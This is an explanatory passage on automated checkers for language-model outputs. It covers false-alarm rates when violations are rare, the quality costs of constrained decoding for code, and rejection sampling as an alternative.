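Reliable checkers are harder to build for text than for a pendulum. A program can test exactly whether a given word appears, but it can miss an address that is spelled out, translated or split across several answers. False alarms also come to outnumber correct detections as violations become rare. If the model violates the constraint once in 10,000 outputs, the same checker blocks about 100 good outputs for every bad one.

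An override can also damage the outputs it allows, particularly if it acts while the model is still writing. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) argues that constrained decoding, which blocks continuations that break a checker's rules, harms generated code when the programs the model is likely to write, those the user wants and those the checker accepts do not match. If the checker rejects a valid construct that the model relies on, the model has to continue from text it would rarely have produced.

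Checking only finished outputs and sampling again after each rejection avoids this problem. The accepted outputs follow the model's own distribution with flagged outputs removed. A penalised model reaches this distribution only in the limit of an infinite multiplier. However, if the checker flags 99% of outputs for a prompt, finding an acceptable one takes 100 attempts on average.
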